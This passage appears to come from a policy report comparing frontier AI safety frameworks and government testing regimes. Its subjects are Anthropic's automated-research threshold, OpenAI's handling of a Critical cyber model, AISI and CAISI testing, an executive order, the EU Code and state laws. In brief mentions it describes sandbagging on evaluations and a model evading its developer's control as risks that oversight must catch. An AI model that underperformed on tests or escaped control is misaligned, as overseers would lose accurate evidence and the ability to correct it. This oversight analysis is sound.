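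This compromise works less well for commercial secrets. An independent biosecurity expert can confirm that a pathogen's name should stay out of a report, and readers lose little by not knowing it. But in METR's assessment of Anthropic, the missing data were central to judging how much AI had sped up research. SecureBio and METR both say whether their redactions affect the conclusions, so readers can at least tell when they have to take an important judgment on trust.

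## How company frameworks turn test results into decisions

The companies that run most of these tests also decide how to respond to the results. Their safety frameworks list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections that would then be needed, but leave much to judgment. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic said its newest model did not appear to have met the company's threshold for automated research. A day later, Anthropic disclosed that the company had met the threshold anyway because of what it expected from future models.

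### The common structure

Under most frameworks, the company chooses areas of risk, describes a dangerous level of ability in each, tests how close its models are to that level, and sets out the protections it would need. Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lays out these steps in the most detail. Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and defines a Critical Capability Level, the minimum ability a model would need to do so. It also sets an alert threshold to warn staff if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off the alert, Google studies it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the model has reached the critical level, Google writes a safety case, and an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before external release.

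If Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level, its response plan can also be to change the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether that was the reason or the company simply wanted to proceed.

OpenAI uses two capability levels, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model at High could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, while a model at Critical could create new ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no such levels and instead pairs each threshold with two sets of protections. Anthropic plans to adopt the first set whatever its rivals do. It recommends the second, stronger set for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt it alone.

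The table compares these policies with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. For OpenAI, some entries describe how the company handled GPT-6 Astra.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
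| Biology threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons; a second threshold covers novel weapons | High: could amplify existing pathways to severe harm | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyber threshold | None | Critical: develops working exploits for unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
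| AI-research threshold | Could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Critical: could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm | Has substantially accelerated AI progress; a higher level covers full automation of any research team |
| Timing | Risk report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | Astra: during development and before release | Before a new model's first external release, and after gains that could undermine the case for accepting its risk |
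| Safety margin | No fixed margin | Astra: stronger controls once OpenAI could not rule out Critical | Alert thresholds that should give warning before a critical level |
| Outside review | Required if a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, or if the company's oversight trust asks | Astra: planned tests by government agencies and selected safety organizations | Where Google considers it appropriate |
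| Response | Planned protections; a delay only in certain competitive situations | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Safety case and adequate security before external release |

Other developers' policies differ most in what they require when a model is too dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared 12 companies' policies and found that eight, including Meta's but not xAI's, set conditions for halting development. Meta's policy also covered elicitation and how often to test, while xAI's covered neither, though both companies may have revised their policies since. The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI calls for suspending development or deployment when a result falls in the red zone.

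### How the details change the outcome

The same test result can have different consequences at different companies. A model that breaks into a well-protected network could reach a formal threshold at OpenAI or Google, but Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August risk report, Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but still thinks Anthropic needs to address them. Anthropic can restrict a model's hacking abilities under its other policies, as it has done with its public models, but outsiders then have no stated threshold to hold it to.

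Companies can also use one baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and another to decide whether to release it. Google measures a model's contribution to misuse against a world without generative AI. But when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether rivals already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. A model can therefore reach the critical level and still be released with weaker protections than Google would otherwise want.

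Anthropic restricts this kind of reasoning by requiring additional approval. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve a risk report and any plans that follow from it. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

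A fixed testing schedule becomes less protective as progress speeds up. Anthropic gives an example in which computing and methods together improve ninefold in a year. Six months between reports would then allow a threefold improvement, or a ninefold one if progress were twice as fast. The company's 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or after six months of other improvements. The current policy partly makes up for its fixed schedule by requiring an extra analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

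Reports also describe protections that may not be working as intended. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and then revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. During those months, a decision based on the model's ability and the company's list of safeguards would have rested on the false assumption that the classifiers were working without this gap.

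### Acting before the tests give an answer

When a model passes the hardest available tests, the company can look for a harder test or add protections while still unsure whether the model needs them.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections, a package of misuse safeguards and security controls, to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model required them. Anthropic called this a "precautionary and provisional action", according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

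After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on August 6, 2026, that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra, and it announced this the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra for risky actions whenever the model worked as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

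OpenAI had to decide much of this response along the way. When it adopted the framework in 2025, it had not yet specified what it would do at Critical, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Less than a month after the warning, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and released it with stronger safeguards. Reaching the highest level changed how OpenAI developed and released the model but did not prevent its release.

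The two approaches treat uncertainty differently. Suppose the evidence suggests a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that waits until crossing is more likely than not would add no protections, while one that acts unless it can rule out the danger would add them. The second approach sometimes imposes filters on legitimate users for no benefit. For biological weapons, that burden is probably small compared with the harm from leaving a capable model unprotected.

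Precaution works best when the protection already exists. Anthropic could turn on filters for Opus 4 while it kept studying the model. But for automated research, it recommends security strong enough to stop even groups backed by leading states, and its plan includes unconventional research into how to achieve unprecedented security. If a company can't rule out that its model has reached the automated research threshold, it has to slow down or continue without the recommended protection.

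### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

Anthropic's automated research threshold applies if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubling.

Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean making as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. If an ordinary year brings a ninefold improvement, a doubled year brings an 81-fold one (9 × 9). Someone who took "double" to mean an 18-fold improvement would declare the threshold met when progress was only about 1.3 times as fast as before.

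The definition also requires the new pace to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not apply if AI were only offsetting a slowdown, leaving overall progress steady.

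Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. On November 2, in a revised filing for its stock offering, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment three days later, and the next day Cotra argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra reasoned that the pace of progress had roughly doubled in a year, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing.

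Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic said in its next filing, on November 10, that it had met the threshold. The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. The decision depends on how someone interprets the evidence and the definition of the threshold.

| Comparison | Pace relative to baseline | Has it doubled? |
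|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 | Yes, or nearly |
| METR's estimate from Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 | Just short, but within the margin of error |
| The same index, with all developers' models | 1.4 | No |
| METR's overall judgment, compared with the pace expected without AI | About 1.7 | No |
| Anthropic's expectations for future models | Not published | Yes, according to Anthropic |

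METR's guess about AI's share of the speedup implies that Anthropic's pace without AI would be about 1.2 times its old pace, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. On this reading, Anthropic would have to progress at about 2.4 times its old pace (2 × 1.2) to meet the threshold.

That is a literal reading of the first comparison, but it makes another condition almost redundant. If the comparison already removes every other cause, Anthropic would hardly need to add that AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Cotra's looser reading is to compare the current pace with the historical one and then determine whether AI caused the change. This fits the whole definition better.

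The result also depends on the historical period used for comparison. METR used the average pace over 19 months, but the policy's baseline is the fastest extended pace without significant help from AI. If that pace was 20% above the average, METR's estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Anthropic was also fairly confident that its speedup in 2025 had causes other than AI. If that faster period lasted long enough to count as the baseline, the pace since then might be well below double.

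People who agree on the numbers can still disagree about how sure they need to be before acting. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. A rule requiring the company to act unless it could show that it had not crossed the threshold would probably have applied in July.

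Google's equivalent threshold requires only that AI progress be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". This avoids an argument over whether 1.9 is close enough to 2, but people could disagree about what counts as substantial, with one accepting a 40% increase and another waiting for a doubling. The threshold also applies only after AI has sped up progress, so any earlier warning has to come from Google's alert thresholds.

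Anthropic's definition allows the company to act on what it expects. This is an advantage because the research that produces faster progress is already over by the time benchmarks show it. Anthropic acknowledged in its stock filings that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check a decision based on forecasts they haven't seen. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

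### What meeting the threshold changed

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or models. It also plans more thorough alignment testing and wants its staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all participants in its established bug bounties combined. These measures could reduce the risk, but none requires the company to slow its research.

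Two stronger provisions apply to "highly capable" models. If a risk report covers such a model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk, Anthropic must get an outside review. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

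Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it crosses the automated research threshold. But the company based its November determination on its overall progress and expected models, and didn't consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic could therefore have met the threshold without having a model that triggers the mandatory review. The provision on delays also covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so it might apply sooner, but only if the company has a clear lead.

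Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic went further than those planned measures on November 30, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. The policy allows the company to take such precautions at any time.

### Company discretion and outside rules

Before 2026, Anthropic's policy was closer to a fixed rule. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it tied required protections to levels of ability and included a commitment to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with its current mix of company plans and industry-wide recommendations. It argued mainly that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would no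 longer be able to do safety research on leading models.

Experience with fixed tests also supports discretion. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance because they could miss new risks or set off an alarm too early. It also dropped a required sixfold safety buffer because the science of evaluation could not support such a precise margin. If a 2023 policy had tied protections to a particular virology score, a company might have had to either follow an outdated rule or openly break it. Discretion can also lead a company to be more cautious than its rules require, as Anthropic's pause in November shows.

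Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But a commenter on the LessWrong version recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz likewise asks how much Anthropic benefited from people who relied on the promises it later abandoned.

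The strongest reason for outside rules is that a company can change its own when they become burdensome. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, two of which changed the automated research threshold. The July revision fixed a real problem, but outsiders have no independent way to block a revision made for worse reasons.

Competition makes this problem worse. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI reserved the right to change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. If each company may relax its safeguards because another has done so, all of them can end up less careful than any of them wanted to be. A rule that applied to every leading developer would remove that reason for relaxing safeguards.

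Anthropic's argument that pausing alone is dangerous because rivals would continue is also an argument for a rule that binds those rivals. In its policy, the company says the best arrangement is probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that includes outside testing and limits on the speed of AI progress.

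A regulator could set a threshold without tying it to a fixed benchmark score. For example, it could require a company to show that its weights are safe from a particular kind of attacker, and let the tests change as models improve. This would leave room for technical judgment but give the final decision to someone who doesn't profit from the release. The regulator would need enough expertise and access to private evidence to challenge the company's case, and would have to decide before the next model made the evidence out of date.

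## How governments test models and what their rules require

Britain and the United States have government institutes that test frontier models, but developers take part by choice. The European Union and California legally require developers to assess severe risks and report on them, but leave most of the testing to the developers.

### AISI's voluntary access

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, and no British law requires developers to give it their models. Developers that cooperate give AISI early versions of their models, often with safeguards switched off. They sometimes also share information customers can't see, such as the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors. AISI reports its findings to the developer and publishes some of them.

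AISI's testing can make a model safer before release. For example, OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that AISI reported in GPT-5.6. But AISI has no legal power to delay a release, so it couldn't make OpenAI wait when a configuration problem kept it from checking the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

A developer that dislikes the results can also stop sharing its models, so AISI, like METR, has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. Open-weight models are an exception because AISI can download them itself, but only after the developer publishes the weights.

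### CAISI's work and the limits on it

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI also tests models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier partners, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

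A month later, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

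Since June, NIST has posted CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI and AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3, an announcement about GLM-5.3, and draft guidance on measuring uplift. All three models are Chinese, and NIST's list shows no comparable report on an American model from those months. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models may also have become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, cites reports that CAISI no longer publishes its findings on propaganda and censorship in those models.

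The Kimi K3 assessment shows why it can be useful to publish results quickly. UK AISI and CAISI published the assessment a week after the model came out and four days before its weights were due to be released. They warned that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. This gave defenders a few days to prepare before anyone could download the model.

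CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. Collin Burns was director for four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The director of NIST has run the center since then. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to two White House officials. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally.

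Critics of the change fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Others think the change could bring the center more influence and money. Both are possible because, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, no statute sets out CAISI's current responsibilities. An administration can expand or shrink them without asking Congress.

CAISI's budget also limits what it can test. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI gets. A laboratory trial like Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million, would use almost a fifth of CAISI's annual budget.

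### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind the reported pause on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. It also told them to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The NSA is the intelligence agency that breaks codes and protects classified government networks.

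The order also called for a voluntary framework with three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

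The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Thirty days is probably enough for automated cyber tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's hardest range took just over five hours, but it is much too short for a trial like Active Site's, which lasted eight weeks. The order's benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so any government testing for biological weapons or loss of control has to happen under separate arrangements, such as CAISI's agreements.

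The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory license or approval for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the agencies have lost cybersecurity expertise through staff cuts, and that the Treasury Department, which has a leading role under the order, lacks the expertise to make up for the loss.

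### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework's tests as voluntary assessments, before wider release, of what models could do in a cyberattack. A White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

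The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the government decides that a model is dangerous or what it then asks the developer to do.

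The framework may also affect testing in Britain. Under a reported request, US agencies would test new models before AISI does. If a developer sets aside four weeks for government testing and US agencies use three, AISI would have one week left. It might still run its automated cyber tests, but it would have little time to attack the safeguards, wait for repairs and attack them again.

Developers may also feel pressure to share their models, even though the framework is voluntary. Before the framework existed, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable, according to the news site KQ2. Officials worried that people could get around the models' safeguards. In the same period, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its strongest model to partners that officials had approved. Anthropic released new versions of both its models in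 September, but the government had shown that it could restrict a model without a licensing law.

### Secrecy and the power to judge

There are good reasons to keep cyber benchmarks secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to fall just short of the threshold. A hostile government could use detailed results to choose which models to steal or which attacks to try. The NSA may also have tests based on software flaws or methods it can't reveal. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, accepts that the NSA's expertise is critical and that adversaries may try to steal American technology. But his letter asks the White House to let CAISI publish findings where possible, because this helps other researchers and warns businesses about insecure Chinese models.

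Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems that collect sensitive details about models and cyber threats could become targets.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the concentration of authority more than to secrecy. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. Suppose the threshold is 60% on a set of hacking tasks, and a model scores 45% with a small token budget but would score 70% with a larger one. If the NSA chose the smaller budget, it would treat the model as below the threshold, and nobody outside the government would know that the choice of budget had determined the result.

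To address this, the federation proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. The centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and restrictions on their outside work mean they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none.

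These centers would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government. They work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. They could still catch a badly chosen token budget or a faulty grader, but they would be a weaker check against political pressure from the government.

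The case for secrecy is also stronger for the framework's exploit tasks, which could help an attacker if published, than for its trusted-partner qualifications, which probably would not. The government could explain its procedures while keeping the tasks and detailed scores classified.

### The companies' pledge to hire auditors

In September 2026, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They have since agreed to deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

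By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The audits themselves have no deadline, so a company could keep its promise in December by signing a contract. The auditors may also start work before anyone has written the standards they are supposed to check. The pledge may change little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have agreements with outside evaluators. It could matter more at a company that has rarely given outsiders access, if the auditor can see internal models and report unwelcome findings. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies carried out the pact.

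### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union relies much more on law. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

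The chapter sets a standard for evaluations without choosing the tests:

- **Rigor:** A result must reflect the model's behavior and not a flaw in the test, must be relevant to conditions outside the test, and must be reproducible.
- **Elicitation:** Developers must use state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating a model, and must try to prevent sandbagging. Their efforts should at least match what a realistic attacker could do, and should take into account the tools the model will have in use.
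- **Outside evaluators:** Qualified independent evaluators must test the model as well, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this step if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.
- **Reporting:** The developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards around the time of release. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

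The phrase "state of the art" lets the standard rise without a new law. A test that stopped at 2.5 million tokens might have been adequate in 2025, but AISI has since found that leading models keep improving on cyber tasks at 50 million. The AI Office could now reasonably ask a developer why its test stopped at 2.5 million. But what the phrase requires is still open to dispute, because no rule sets a minimum number of tokens, runs or hours of expert work.

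The exception for similarly safe models spares developers from repeating expensive tests after a minor update, but the developer is the first to judge whether the two models are similar enough. A small rise in average scores could hide a large rise in one dangerous skill.

The AI Office sees much more than the public does. Developers need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Unlike AISI, which relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, the office can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so.

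The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model from the market.

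### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and has additional rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out certain crimes or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

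The larger developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, test models against them, and use outside assessors. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

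SB 53 has no rules on elicitation and doesn't require outside testing. A developer could comply by accurately reporting a weak test that it ran alone. The law mainly makes company promises enforceable, since the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. The company can still weaken the framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days if the change is material.

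California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while a company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million under the EU's law. The public record that California's law creates may be a stronger incentive than the fine, because investors, journalists and courts can use it too.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

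A computing threshold is easy to apply, but it becomes a poorer guide to ability as training methods improve. If developers need a quarter as much computing each year to reach the same ability, and a model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train one year, an equally capable model would take 5 × 10²⁵ the next. The newer model would fall below the states' threshold but remain above the EU's.

Congress could also override parts of the state laws. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 on a bipartisan draft bill that would create a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws.

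### NIST guidance and the International Network

NIST's guidance has no legal force but gives more practical advice on testing than the state laws do. Its draft guide to managing misuse risk, NIST AI 800-1, advises developers to start with threat models, measure how much a model adds to what attackers could already do, and test safeguards with red teams before release. The second draft, from January 2025, added detailed advice on evaluations and appendices on cyber, chemical and biological misuse. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes that draft but no final version.

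More recent drafts deal with particular kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on automated tests of language models and agents, with comments due by the end of March 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft framework that NIST released in August for organizations that want to build their own evaluations. NIST is also taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a guide to measuring uplift. That guide could be especially useful because existing uplift trials differ in participants, baselines and time limits, which makes them hard to compare.

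Governments also work on common methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, under an earlier name, and includes government bodies from Britain, the United States, the EU and other countries. Its members have run three joint testing exercises and published lists of key practices and open questions, including the best practices for third-party evaluators released in July 2026.

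The network can't compel a company or a government to follow its advice. It could still affect binding rules, because a regulator that has to decide whether a test was state of the art needs an agreed account of good practice. Common methods could also let governments divide the work. If US agencies tested a model first, seeing their settings and transcripts would let AISI spend its own time on different tests, so it would lose less by going second. That depends on the US government being willing to share that material.

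### The regimes compared

| Regime | Scope | Legal force | Test detail | Elicitation | Outside access | Publication | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI testing | Models that developers share, and open-weight models | Voluntary | AISI designs or chooses the tests | Extensive, including large token budgets | Early and reduced-safeguard versions, if the developer agrees | Selected results | The developer decides |
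| CAISI testing | Models covered by agreements, and Chinese models | Voluntary | CAISI designs or chooses the tests | Often uses models with reduced safeguards | Government experts, sometimes in classified facilities | Reports on Chinese models; a reported pause since June 2026 | The developer decides |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Voluntary | Classified | Not public | Up to 30 days for the government, then trusted partners | Framework unpublished | Designation as a covered model; no power to license |
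| EU AI Act and Code | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The Act is binding; the Code is one way to comply | Standards for rigor, but no fixed tests | State of the art, with efforts to prevent sandbagging | Independent evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office can demand access | Full report to the AI Office; public summaries where necessary | Fines up to 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal |
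| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Binding | The developer chooses | No standard | Large developers disclose any outside evaluation | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Fines up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Binding from January 1, 2027 | The developer chooses | No standard | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
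| NIST misuse guidance | General-purpose models that could be misused | Voluntary draft | Advice based on threat models | Advice on realistic attackers | Encouraged | Encouraged | None |
| Company frameworks | Risks and thresholds the company chooses | Voluntary, but California can fine large developers that break their own | The company chooses | Varies; some policies leave it out | Usually by invitation | System cards and risk reports, often redacted | The company decides |
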